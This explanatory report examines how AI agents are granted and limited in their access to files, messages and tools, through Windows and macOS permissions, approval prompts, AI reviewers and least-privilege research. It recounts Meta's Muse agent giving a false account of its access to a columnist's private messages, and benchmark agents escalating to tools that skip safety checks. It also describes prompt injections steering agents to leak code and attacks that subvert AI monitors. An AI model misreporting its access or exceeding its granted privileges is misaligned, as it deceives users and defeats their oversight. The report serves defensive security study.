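| Location service | Turn it off, or allow only an approximate position | The user types in the departure city |
| Nearby Wi-Fi networks | Refuse precise location | Almost none |
| Internet address | Block outbound connections, or use a VPN | Without a connection, no flight search; with a VPN, sites may show another country's version |
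| Photo metadata | Remove it before the agent gets the photos | Almost none |
| Calendar | Share only when the user is busy | The agent can't see which city a meeting is in |
| Earlier bookings | Keep them in a folder the agent can't read | The agent can't change a trip or spot a clash |
| Time zone | Set the sandbox's clock to a neutral zone | The agent may misread departure times |

Refusing precise location and removing metadata from photos are sensible defaults for an agent that handles travel, because these measures interfere least with its work. Hiding the calendar or earlier bookings interferes much more, since the agent may then book a flight from the wrong city. Sharing only the calendar entries and bookings for the trip in question is better.

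The expenses task is harder because the agent can't add the hotel bill without reading an invoice that names the city, even though it doesn't need to know where the employee is. If she wants to keep her whereabouts from others, she has to limit where the agent can send the invoice's text, as with the suppliers' bank details.

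## Asking the user: folder consent, whole-disk access and approval prompts

Developers and administrators can't foresee every task a user will give an agent when they write a policy, so Windows, macOS and most agent software leave some decisions to the user. The operating systems' prompts mainly cover lasting permissions, such as access to a folder. Many agents also show approval prompts for single actions.

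### Six folders on Windows

In late 2025, Microsoft began testing its agent workspace, where agents run under their own accounts. The support page at first implied that turning the feature on also gave agents access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Windows Latest asked Microsoft about this, and on 5 December the company updated the page. Microsoft says newer preview builds of Windows ask for the user's consent when an agent requests files in these folders.

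The user answers "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent, and can change the answer later in Settings. But each answer covers all six folders, so a user can't give an agent access to Documents without also giving it access to Pictures. Each answer also covers both reading and writing, so if the employee from the invoice example kept her invoices in Documents, she couldn't let an agent read them without also letting it change them. One of Microsoft's principles is that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". The folder consent is specific to one agent, but it isn't granular, and "always" has no end date.

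Choosing "never" protects only the six folders. Agent accounts can still open any folder that all signed-in accounts on the computer can open, which normally includes new folders at the top of the C: drive. An agent that the employee had refused could therefore still open her `C:\Work\Invoices` folder. She would also have to check the agent connectors, such as those for File Explorer and System Settings, which have separate settings with the same three choices.

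In June 2026, Microsoft's support page listed only three choices for agents' access on Windows: always, ask and never. Some later reports describe three levels of access, called Blocked, Recommended and Unrestricted. It is unclear whether these levels replace the earlier choices, or what each level allows.

Companies may get some control over how long a consent lasts. Mynavi News' *Windows 11のAI機能を無効化できない？* (2026) cites a survey of Windows policies by the news site Neowin that includes one called AgentConsentDuration. Microsoft offers it on the Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise editions, but not on Home or Pro.

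Microsoft also plans to make Windows ask before any ordinary program uses files, the camera or the microphone, as phones do, according to Maruccia in *Windows 11's next security push borrows heavily from smartphones*. He recalls that User Account Control, the confirmation prompts introduced with Windows Vista, frustrated many users. Microsoft has improved the prompts a lot since then, but many experienced users still turn them off.

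### Folder permissions and Full Disk Access on macOS

Since macOS 10.15, Apple has required apps to get the user's consent before opening files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or network volumes. For macOS 26, the Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) also lists removable drives, other companies' cloud folders and Time Machine backups. Users can allow or refuse access to each folder separately, which they can't do for the six folders on Windows.

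macOS doesn't ask every time. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025), it normally treats a clear action by the user as consent. If she picks a file in an app's Open window, the app gets the file without a prompt. If the app goes to a protected folder by itself, macOS asks her, and the app then appears in a list called Files & Folders, with a setting for that folder. This avoids many prompts and ties access to something the user has just done. An agent that controls the mouse weakens that tie, because macOS may treat a file the agent picked as one the user picked.

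Command-line tools have no window in which to ask for permission, so macOS applies the permissions of the app that started them. For a coding agent, this app is often Terminal. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains that many people give Terminal Full Disk Access so that the tools they run from it inherit that access. If a user did this years ago for a search tool, any coding agent she starts from Terminal today also has Full Disk Access.

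Full Disk Access replaces the choice of folders with a single switch. Apple offers it for programs such as backup software. Shivam reports that it covers Mail, Messages and Safari data, Time Machine backups and some administrative settings. Apple requires the user to add the app in System Settings, so an app can't grant itself this access. Full Disk Access doesn't override ordinary file permissions or access lists, so the app still can't read a file that only another account may read.

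People grant Full Disk Access more often than they need to. The Eclectic Light Company says it is usually the simplest first step when folder permissions cause trouble, but warns that this can leave many apps with access to private data they don't need. macOS also makes the switch easy to find. When an app tries to read a protected file without permission, macOS refuses and adds the app to the Full Disk Access list with its switch off, according to International Business Times UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access*. The developer then only has to send the user to that screen.

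Agents have made these broad grants more common and more risky. Unlike a backup program, which copies files by fixed rules, an agent can interpret what it reads and act on it. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that Mac apps for agents such as OpenClaw, Dots and Muse often encourage users to grant Full Disk Access. In August 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature to its ChatGPT Mac app that reads and sends text messages. The feature requires Full Disk Access, according to *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps* (Lung, 2026). A user who wants a summary of one conversation must therefore also give the app access to her mail and browsing history.

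### The dispute over Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Jason Aten, a technology columnist at Inc. magazine, installed it on his iPhone and on a Mac mini that he uses to test agents. According to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*, Muse sent him a notification on 19 September suggesting a topic for a column. The suggestion drew on a private conversation in Apple's Messages app about the new iPhones and mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline.

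TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes Aten as saying that he never allowed Muse to read his messages and remembers choosing not to. When he asked Muse how it knew about a conversation, it replied that it had seen notifications on his Mac, not the messages themselves. Aten then found that Muse had synced his Messages database up to row 187,462. He wasn't sure how many messages that represented, but he thought it was far more than notifications could explain. He also confirmed that he had not given Muse Full Disk Access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*.

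Meta disputes this. On 30 September its spokesman Andy Stone said that Muse can read messages only after the user grants Full Disk Access in macOS and turns on the Messages connector in Muse. Meta also claims that even a bug in its software could not bypass macOS permissions. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs conceded that Muse had described its access wrongly, but Meta did not concede that the access was unauthorised. Aten replied that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse did not appear in the Mac's list.

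In *Muse privacy and trust*, Mac developer Manton Reece (2026) describes trying to read the Messages database on his own computer from an app that, like Muse, doesn't run in a sandbox. macOS blocked the app because it lacked Full Disk Access. When the app tried to get the data through another program that had the permission, macOS showed a separate prompt, which Reece thinks Aten would have noticed. His tests support Meta's description of how macOS normally works, but they can't rule out a fault on Aten's Mac.

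Centrum.cz lists several remaining explanations: Aten may have granted the permission earlier and forgotten, the settings screen may have displayed it wrongly, he may have misread what had synced, or there may have been a real bug. Muse's absence from the settings list is odd whichever side is right. If Aten had granted access, Muse should have appeared there with its switch on. If Muse had tried to read the database without permission, macOS would normally have blocked it and listed it with the switch off.

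Both sides agree that Muse gave a false explanation of its own access. A model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, so users shouldn't rely on them to learn which permissions an agent has. The list in System Settings is better evidence, but it shows only the current settings. A dated record of every grant might have settled the dispute. Microsoft's principles for agents on Windows call for something similar, a log of the agent's activity that shows whether anyone has tampered with it.

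### Apple's new warning screen

On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. It warned that some developers used the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding, but it did not mention Muse or Meta. Apple said that people would in future be able to grant this access only through "very explicit user action".

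In the second test version of macOS 27.3, which Apple released in mid-November, a user who tries to give an app Full Disk Access sees a warning that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data from" that app. According to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*, the user must then review and accept what the app will be able to do, including reading, changing, deleting and exporting all data, and viewing hidden and recently deleted photos.

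The same test version splits another broad permission in two, according to International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. In macOS 27.2, a single setting lets an app send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps. The new settings are Accessibility, for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, for automation. With the override, users choose which apps an agent may control, so they could allow it to use Mail but not Messages. They can also require approval each time an app needs access.

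These smaller grants may do more good than the warning, which can discourage a user from giving an agent the whole disk but doesn't help her give the agent only what it needs. The new screen also encourages users to share specific folders instead, but this may not work for messages. In early November, a researcher known as pdfu found an unfinished feature called Private Folders in the first test version, and the news site 9to5Mac cautioned that the feature might not be able to open the folder with the Messages database. If it can't, apps that read messages will still need access to the whole disk.

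The new screens apply only to new requests. Apps that already have Full Disk Access keep it, so people who approved an agent before the update will have to find the setting themselves to reconsider that approval. Makers of backup and assistive software can apply to keep the earlier behaviour for new installations, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026).

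Some early testers complained on Reddit that they couldn't dismiss the menu bar indicator that appears whenever one app controls another through the override. One called it "super annoying", especially for window-management apps the tester had already approved. In the third test version, Apple removed options that had let testers turn off some of the new protections, but also made granting access slightly easier. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that the button for adding an app now shows apps that have recently asked for access.

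Apple published the third public beta of macOS 27.3 on 1 December 2026 and had not yet released the update to all users, according to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026). International Business Times Australia expected the full release that month but noted that details could change.

| Permission | Smallest grant | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
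| Agent access to folders, Windows preview | All six folders, for one agent | One request, or until the user changes it |
| Files & Folders, macOS | One folder, for one app | Until the user turns it off |
| Full Disk Access, before macOS 27.3 | The whole disk, for one app | Until the user turns it off |
| App control, macOS 27.3 beta | Chosen apps, for one app | One request, or until the user changes it |
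| Claude in Chrome | One action on one site | One action, or until the user revokes it |

### What a 93% approval rate means

Approval prompts avoid the problem of lasting grants because each one covers a single action. A coding agent may ask before it runs a command, and the user can read the command and refuse it. But an agent that runs 100 commands in an afternoon may ask 100 times.

Parkinson and colleagues argue that people tend to approve broad permissions to get on with their work. In support, they cite one developer's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure suggests habituation, where people react less to something the more often they encounter it. A user who has approved 50 harmless commands may not read the next one closely.

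A high approval rate doesn't prove this, though, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Most of the agent's commands are probably reasonable steps towards what the user just asked it to do. If 93% of the requests were harmless and users judged every one correctly, they would also approve 93%.

An approval rate doesn't show how well a user guards against harmful actions. Suppose two users each get 1,000 prompts, 5 of them for harmful actions. The first reads every prompt and refuses all 5 harmful actions and 65 safe ones she doesn't want, for a total of 70. The second refuses 70 at random without reading any. Both approve 93% of their prompts, but the second user will on average refuse only 0.35 of the 5 harmful actions (5 × 0.07).

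A better test would measure how often users approve actions they should refuse. A company could mix harmless imitations of dangerous requests with the real ones, as companies do when they send their staff fake phishing emails. Researchers could also measure whether people answer faster and approve more as a session goes on. It would be good evidence of habituation if users refused most of the fake requests in the first hour but few in the fourth.

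Even careful users may be unable to judge an approval prompt. It may contain a long command that runs a script the agent just wrote, and the user would have to read the script to know what it does. Someone who isn't a programmer can often say whether an agent should pay a supplier, but not whether it should run a particular command.

Parkinson and colleagues point out that systems rarely take account of what an agent already holds or how often it has asked. Letting an agent connect to the internet is fairly harmless if it has read nothing private, but much less so if it has just read the payroll. If the prompt is the same in both cases, the user has to remember what the agent has read.

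### Ways to ask less often

A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts because the agent needs no approval for anything the sandbox's policy allows. Suppose an agent has to read 300 invoices and update the September report. If it had to ask before each file operation, the employee would get 301 prompts. In a sandbox with the policy from the earlier example, it would ask only when it needed the August report, and the employee could consider that one request carefully.

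The remaining prompts matter more, however. If GitHub Copilot's sandbox blocks a command and the user then approves it, the command runs outside the sandbox, so a user who automatically approves such requests loses most of the protection. The sandbox also doesn't prompt about harmful actions that the policy allows, such as copying a supplier's bank details into the September report.

A product can also remember an answer and apply it to later requests, which works well when the rule is narrow. Always allowing a command that lists changed files carries little risk, but always allowing Python permits nearly anything a Python script can do. The user may not realize this from the prompt, because she sees a harmless script when she agrees and the agent may run a different one later.

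OpenClaw's setup on Windows lets users save many permission choices at once. According to Shivam, they choose a profile called Read-only, Standard or Full access and can then adjust individual permissions, for example so that the agent may always use the device's location but must ask before each screen capture. The Read-only profile lets the agent see the screen, though its name might lead a user to expect that the agent sees only the files she gives it.

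Saved answers also become outdated. The employee may have allowed an agent to read Downloads for a task in March, and that permission may still apply in October. If it expired after a week, she could reconsider, but she would have another prompt to answer. The Eclectic Light Company recommends checking the Full Disk Access list from time to time, which relies on users remembering to do it.

Refusing access by default can also reduce prompts. Before macOS 27, an app that tried to open another developer's app data could trigger a prompt. macOS now refuses such requests without asking, though users can still allow them in Privacy & Security settings, according to Apple's release notes as quoted in Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*. This suits access that few apps need, and it prevents users from approving a request just to dismiss the prompt. But an agent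 that needs the data will fail, and the user won't know why unless the agent's developer explains the refusal.

Some products let users skip most approval prompts. *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026) describes a setting that lets Microsoft's Copilot Cowork act automatically, either for one account or for everyone on the computer. Whether this is reasonable depends on what else limits the agent. An unsupervised agent can do a great deal of damage if it has Full Disk Access and the user's email, but only limited damage if it has just a folder of invoices and no internet connection.

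### Automatic reviewers

A second AI model can also approve or refuse the agent's requests in place of the user. Claude in Chrome relies partly on such checks when it works without asking the user. The second model can examine every request without getting tired, and it takes none of the user's time. But it can make mistakes that a person would not, and hostile text that misleads the agent may also mislead the second model. Parkinson and colleagues cite research in which attackers subverted AI monitors of this kind.

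Few developers have published error rates for reviewers. NVIDIA tested an AI reviewer in OpenShell. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, agents spent ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions trying to get write access to a protected GitHub repository. The reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal, which was malformed and included permission to write. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

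The sessions lasted 9 hours in total, so the reviewer averaged about one decision every 78 seconds. A person could hardly have kept up that pace with full attention, which makes the result encouraging. One wrong approval in 416 decisions is about 0.24%. If the decisions were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.006% to 1.3%. They probably weren't fully independent, because the same agents made many attempts within each session, so the uncertainty is larger.

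That percentage is also the mistake's share of all decisions, not just the dangerous ones. The reviewer would have missed 0.24% of the dangerous proposals if all 416 had included permission to write, but 5% if only 20 had. The report of the test doesn't give the number of dangerous proposals or the number of harmless ones that the reviewer refused. The number of refusals matters because a reviewer that refuses nearly everything would make few wrong approvals but would stop the agent from doing useful work.

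The later rejection shows the value of a second check that doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement. If a reviewer and a separate policy check each miss 1 dangerous request in 100, and they fail for unrelated reasons, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. The test doesn't show how good OpenShell's second check is, because there was only one mistake to catch. The proposal was also malformed. If OpenShell rejected it for that reason rather than for including write permission, a well-formed version might have passed.

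NVIDIA ran the test on its own product, with one kind of target. The result therefore supports using a reviewer together with a fixed policy, but doesn't show that a reviewer could safely replace the policy. A company might let the reviewer approve requests within limits that the reviewer can't change, and send requests beyond those limits to a person.

### What users can and cannot judge

The main argument for asking users is that they know what they want done. If an agent asks to open the August report, the employee knows whether she wanted a comparison with last month. The administrator who wrote the policy doesn't know this, and software that infers it from her request may get it wrong. Her answer can also reflect facts recorded nowhere on the computer, such as that nobody else should see a salary figure in the August report.

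This argument is much weaker for a broad grant. To judge a request for Full Disk Access, she would have to know what is in every folder and message on the Mac, what the agent might do with it over the coming months, and whether someone might mislead the agent with a hidden instruction. Apple's warning lists the kinds of data at risk, but a user who fully understands it still has no way to estimate the risk.

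She may not have a real choice either. If an agent needs Full Disk Access to read her messages, she has to grant far more than she wants to or give up the feature. Her approval then shows that she wants the feature, but not that she thinks the app should see her browsing history. Developers could fix this only if the operating system offered a narrower permission, such as the app-by-app control in macOS 27.3.

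Consent therefore works best for small, specific requests that come up rarely enough for people to read them. Most users can answer "May the agent send this email to this supplier?" A sandbox or a fixed rule can handle routine reads and writes without asking the user, and can block some actions even if the user approves them.

A user's consent also can't settle whether an agent should see other people's information. Apple noted in its October announcement that an app with access to someone's messages may compromise the privacy of everyone who writes to them. Aten's conversation with his co-host and the note from his editor belonged partly to those two people. Even if Aten had knowingly turned on both of Meta's settings, his co-host and editor would have had no say in whether Muse read their words.

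## Fitting permissions to the task

Even if an operating system enforces a policy correctly, the policy may give an agent far too much access. If the policy grants too little, the agent fails or has to ask the user for more. The invoice policy was easy to write because the employee knew in advance which files the task involved. Requests to a general agent are often less predictable, so a person or program has to estimate what access each one needs.

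### Granted and needed permissions

A permission here is a pair of an operation and a resource, such as reading the issues of one GitHub repository. Let G be the set of permissions an agent holds during a task, and N the smallest set it needs to complete the task. Over-privilege is the set of permissions the agent holds but does not need (G ∖ N). The task fails if any permissions it needs are missing (N ∖ G).

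Least privilege means G = N. It is easy to avoid excess permissions by granting none, or missing permissions by granting all, but it is hard to keep both sets small at once.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a GitHub assistant with roughly 40 tools. Suppose its user can access 50 repositories and each tool works on all of them. A broad token then gives the assistant about 40 × 50 = 2,000 permissions, of which it needs two to summarise the open issues of one repository. A narrower token might allow only the 24 read-only tools, on that one repository. If the user next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, it may need to read the build log and the code and then change the code, which the narrower token doesn't allow.

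| Token | Task | Granted | Needed | Over-privilege | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Summarise issues | 2,000 | 2 | 1,998 | 0 |
| Read-only, one repository | Summarise issues | 24 | 2 | 22 | 0 |
| Read-only, one repository | Fix the build | 24 | 3 | 22 | 1 |

In the last row, the assistant has 22 permissions it doesn't need and still can't do the job. Simple counts also treat reading a public issue and deleting a repository as equal, so researchers often give riskier permissions a higher weight. If the assistant needs write access for six minutes but keeps it all day, it is also over-privileged for most of the day.

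The permissions an open-ended task needs are hard to know before it starts because they depend on what the agent finds. If the task is to fix a failed build, for example, the cause may be a mistake in the code, a missing package or an expired key, and each calls for different permissions. The agent has to read the log to find the cause, so it needs some permissions before anyone can work out the rest. There may also be more than one set of permissions that would be enough, because the agent may be able to do the same task with different tools.

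Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply a similar definition to an agent's actions rather than its permissions. They count any tool call or message to another agent as privilege escalation if it falls outside the minimal set of actions needed for the user's request. Their definition assumes an oracle that knows this set, but they acknowledge that the set is "often not known in advance", so a working system has to estimate it.

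### Four ways to estimate what a task needs

A company can give an agent a fixed role, such as "finance assistant", with the same permissions for every task. This is easy to set up and rarely blocks the agent's work. But the role has to cover every task the agent might get. If the role includes 15 permissions and a typical task needs 3, the agent has 12 permissions it doesn't need for that task.

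A person can instead write a policy by hand for one task. Someone who knows the work well may get very close to N, as with the invoices, and can account for things that aren't in the request. The effort is worthwhile for a job that runs every month, but few people will spend ten minutes writing a policy for a request that takes the agent two minutes.

Software can also derive a policy from the user's request, which makes it practical to create a new policy for each task. But requests are often vague, and hostile text may get into the task description. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* describes an architecture that predicts all the permissions before the agent starts, so nothing the agent reads later can influence the prediction. It contrasts this with Conseca, which generates a policy each time the agent attempts an action. A policy generated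 later can use what the agent has learned, but by then the agent may also have read a prompt injection.

Finally, a developer can observe earlier runs and grant whatever the agent used. This can reveal needs nobody would have thought of, such as a cache folder that a test program writes to. The permissions granted depend heavily on which runs the developer observed.

### Learning and Permissive modes in MXC

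Microsoft built this last method into MXC. According to Clubic, MXC has three modes. Enforcement mode blocks any operation the policy doesn't allow. Learning mode blocks the same operations and records each attempt in a JSON report. Permissive mode lets the operations through and records them, so the developer can see what a program uses before setting stricter rules. It doesn't bypass the system's other protections. The reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

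Suppose a coding agent runs a test program that needs a cache folder, a settings file and a test database, none of which the policy allows. In Learning mode, the program may stop when Windows refuses access to the cache folder, and the report then lists only that folder. The developer adds it to the policy, runs the tests again and discovers the settings file, then repeats the process for the database. In Permissive mode, one run would probably reveal all three. But if the agent deletes the database during that run, MXC records the deletion without blocking it. Permissive mode is therefore best for trusted code working on copies of the data.

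An audit option in MXC goes further and writes a policy from a program's recorded activity. It turns the sandbox off while recording, and the project's documentation warns developers never to use it on untrusted code.

A recorded run shows what the agent used on one occasion, which can differ from N in both directions. It may miss a permission the task needs only sometimes. If a permission is necessary in 5% of runs, the chance that 20 independent runs all miss it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. After 60 runs, the chance is still about 5%. A policy based on runs from September could easily fail in January, when the agent first has to open last year's accounts.

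The run may also include access the task doesn't need. An agent that searched the whole home folder for one file will appear to need the whole folder. If the agent followed a hidden instruction during the run, the report will list the attacker's access alongside the legitimate access, and a developer who approves the whole list will make the attacker's access permanent. The report is more useful as a list of candidate permissions. The developer can remove a doubtful entry, rerun several typical tasks, and restore the entry only if one of them fails.

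### Predicting permissions from a request

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tests a method of deriving permissions from a request. Its dataset has 600 made-up tasks for six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. The author trained a fairly small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

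For each task, the model estimates the probability that each of the 15 permissions is necessary. A high-risk permission needs a probability of at least 0.8, a medium-risk one 0.6 and a low-risk one 0.4. The system then removes any permission outside the department's role. Finally, fixed rules break up dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, except in departments whose work requires both.

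To measure exposure, the author gave high-, medium- and low-risk permissions weights of 3, 2 and 1. An agent with all 15 permissions scores 31. The results show how much of that score each method removed, and how many tasks it left without something they needed:

| Permissions granted | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks missing a permission |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Department role | 27.9% | 2% |
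| Model's prediction | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role and prediction | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role, prediction and fixed rules | 84.4% | 23% |

The role left most of the exposure in place, which supports fitting permissions to each task. But the 84% figure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The remaining 16% is mostly access the tasks required. With the model's prediction alone, tasks received permissions worth 4.89 points on average, and only 0.53 of those points were unnecessary. Even a perfect system, which granted exactly N every time, would have removed at most about 85%.

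The missing permissions are the larger problem. They affected 23 of 100 test tasks, so the true rate for tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. Before the test, the author decided that for practical use, fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission, and the share of correct grants, averaged across permissions, should be at least 90%. None of the settings met both conditions. With the same thresholds, Anthropic's larger Claude Haiku 4.5 left 14% of tasks without a permission they needed, but it granted more unnecessary permissions, worth 0.91 points per task instead of 0.53.

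The author argues that splitting broad permissions by the sensitivity of the data would now do more good than improving the model's predictions. For example, reading a database is a single permission in this list, whether the table holds office addresses or salaries, and it alone accounts for 34% of the weighted over-privilege that the trained model granted.

The fixed rules added nothing here because the model hardly ever granted a forbidden combination. When the author tried the rules without the model, as a fallback, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments' roles, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one half of the forbidden pair. A check during the run, when the agent tries to use the second half, should avoid most of these failures, but the author has not tested one.

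The 77% figure is the share of the 600 tasks that would have had the permissions they needed. No agent carried out the tasks, so the share an agent would complete may differ. All the tasks were harmless, so the evaluation did not measure an attack success rate. Training and testing used the same six departments, so a company with other departments might get worse results until it trained the model on its own tasks.

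### When an agent may use several tools

Even when N is estimated well, an agent usually keeps some choice. If two permitted tools can both do the job, it can pick the more powerful one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens and found a rate above 30% for 6 of the 11 agents tested.

ToolPrivBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, has 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the agent a user's task and six tools, three standard and three with higher privileges, any of which can complete the task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager in the company's records. A standard tool does this through the usual personnel system, which checks the change and notifies the people concerned. A higher-privilege tool writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks. To make sure the standard tools were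 enough, the researchers had two language models judge every tool and then had people review the scenarios.

The standard tools fail the first time the agent calls them, with a temporary error such as a lost connection, but work on the second call. The higher-privilege tools work immediately. The agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count a case as over-privileged if the agent calls a higher-privilege tool while it has yet to try at least one of the standard ones.

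The 30% figure therefore mostly reflects how agents react to failure. GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged tool in 53 of the 544 scenarios. It did so 5 times as its first choice, 13 times after one standard tool had failed, and 35 times after two had failed. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Most models were more likely to use administrator rights or skip a safety check than to act on users or systems beyond those the task involved.

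*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. Each chose a higher-privilege tool first in between 0.2% and 12.9% of scenarios. Two of the Qwen models used a higher-privilege tool in 70% to 88% of scenarios when the errors were present, but in 6% to 8% after the errors were removed.

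Some of the rates changed considerably in the rerun. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% to 12.9%, and DeepSeek-v3.2 from 31.8% to 18.6%. Both had been among the six of eleven models above 30% in the original study. Differences in how the two teams ran the models and ordered the tools may explain part of the gap. The five large models in both studies stayed in nearly the same order, so the comparison between them looks more reliable than the count of models above 30%.

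A low rate can also mean that an agent stopped before finishing the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the scenarios in the rerun. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A company may want exactly that when an agent is changing an employee database, but the benchmark counts the task as incomplete. The scoring also doesn't count cases where an agent tries all three standard tools once and then moves to a higher-privilege one, even though a second try of any standard tool would have worked.

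Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from choosing tools with more privileges than a task needs. When Yang and colleagues tested one such method on Qwen2.5-7B, the model's refusals of harmful requests rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its over-privileged choices also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at the choice of tools worked better, cutting the rate of over-privileged choices for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities. The model still chose an over-privileged tool in more than one scenario in four, so the choice can't be left to the model where a mistake would do serious harm.

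### Progent, MiniScope and SEAgent

Several research systems check an agent's actions outside the model. Progent applies a privilege policy to the agent's tool calls. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it narrows the policy automatically during a task but needs approval to expand it. This difference is sensible because wrongly narrowing the policy may delay the work, while wrongly expanding it may give an attacker new access.

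According to Parkinson and colleagues' summary of earlier work, MiniScope derives hierarchies of permissions and enforces limits for each task. In a hierarchy, a broad permission such as full control of a mailbox sits above narrower ones such as reading messages. A program can then look for the narrowest permission that covers the task, which is more practical than asking a user to choose among dozens of permissions with technical names.

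Ji and colleagues object that most rule-based systems, including Progent, focus on single tool calls and simple prompt injections. Their system, SEAgent, tracks information from one step to the next. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which a program can't change the central policy that limits what it may do.

During each round of work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between the user, agents, tools and databases. Each tool has labels that show, for example, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether someone has checked the content it returns. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules, starting with the most specific, and applies the first that matches. Depending on the rule, SEAgent allows the action, refuses it or asks the user.

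One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive action that changes something if unchecked outside content has already reached it. An agent that had just read a web page could still search for another page but not change a security setting. The rule doesn't require anyone to know N. It may also block legitimate work, such as adding a calendar event using a date from an email, if the calendar tool counts as moderately sensitive.

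Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two collections of tests for attacks on agents. SEAgent also completed about as many of the ordinary tasks in API-Bank as the same kind of agent without protection. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools, lost up to 34% in task success and had a false-positive rate of up to 20% on tasks with several tools. SEAgent seems to avoid much of the loss in performance that protection usually causes, at least on these tests.

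The zero is limited evidence that SEAgent would stop other attacks, because Ji and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, for kinds of attack they had already identified. A language model assigned the labels and people checked them, but any wrong label they missed could let an attack through. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, so an attack that the rules don't cover would succeed. The design assumes that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile input prompts it to, but in ToolPrivBench, many agents turned to a more powerful tool after just a temporary error.

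### Elastic least privilege

Systems like these generally refuse an action after the model has chosen it. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed *elastic least privilege*, in which the model takes privilege into account while it plans. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more within limits its owner sets in advance. Every loan has a time limit and a price. A separate program, the issuer, grants and revokes the loans, so the limits don't depend on the model's cooperation.

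The price of a permission rises with its power. In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. The main one combines, in a single session, untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. The issuer refuses any request that would complete the combination, whatever the agent is willing to pay.

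The cost per minute of everything the agent has borrowed is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …), where s = 1 / (1 − φ).

Here w is the weight of each permission, φ is the share of the forbidden combination already present, and h is a surcharge that grows when the agent has made many recent requests. When one of the combination's three elements is present, φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. When two are present, s is 3. The charges come out of the agent's budget, which refills slowly. If it runs out, the issuer withdraws every borrowed permission.

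In the failing build example, the agent has already read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so the charge for reading the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository would add a second element of the forbidden combination. The charge for reading and writing together would then be 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or about 14 with the surcharge for a second request. A careful agent that reads for 6 minutes, adds write access for another 6 and then gives up both would be charged about 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. An agent that requested both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would be charged 20 × 12 = 240 units.

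Each element of the forbidden combination stays on the session's record even after the agent returns the permission that introduced it, because the information remains in the agent's context. In a second example, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The budget slows the agent down, but the agent can still read eight private repositories before the budget runs out. The issuer then refuses permission to publish them because that would complete the forbidden combination, so the fixed prohibition prevents the leak.

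If task after task needs the same temporary permission, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. It also suggests removing permissions that nobody has used. This approach again relies on observing earlier runs, and a person decides before any change becomes permanent. Both examples are simulations with numbers chosen to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence that it works.

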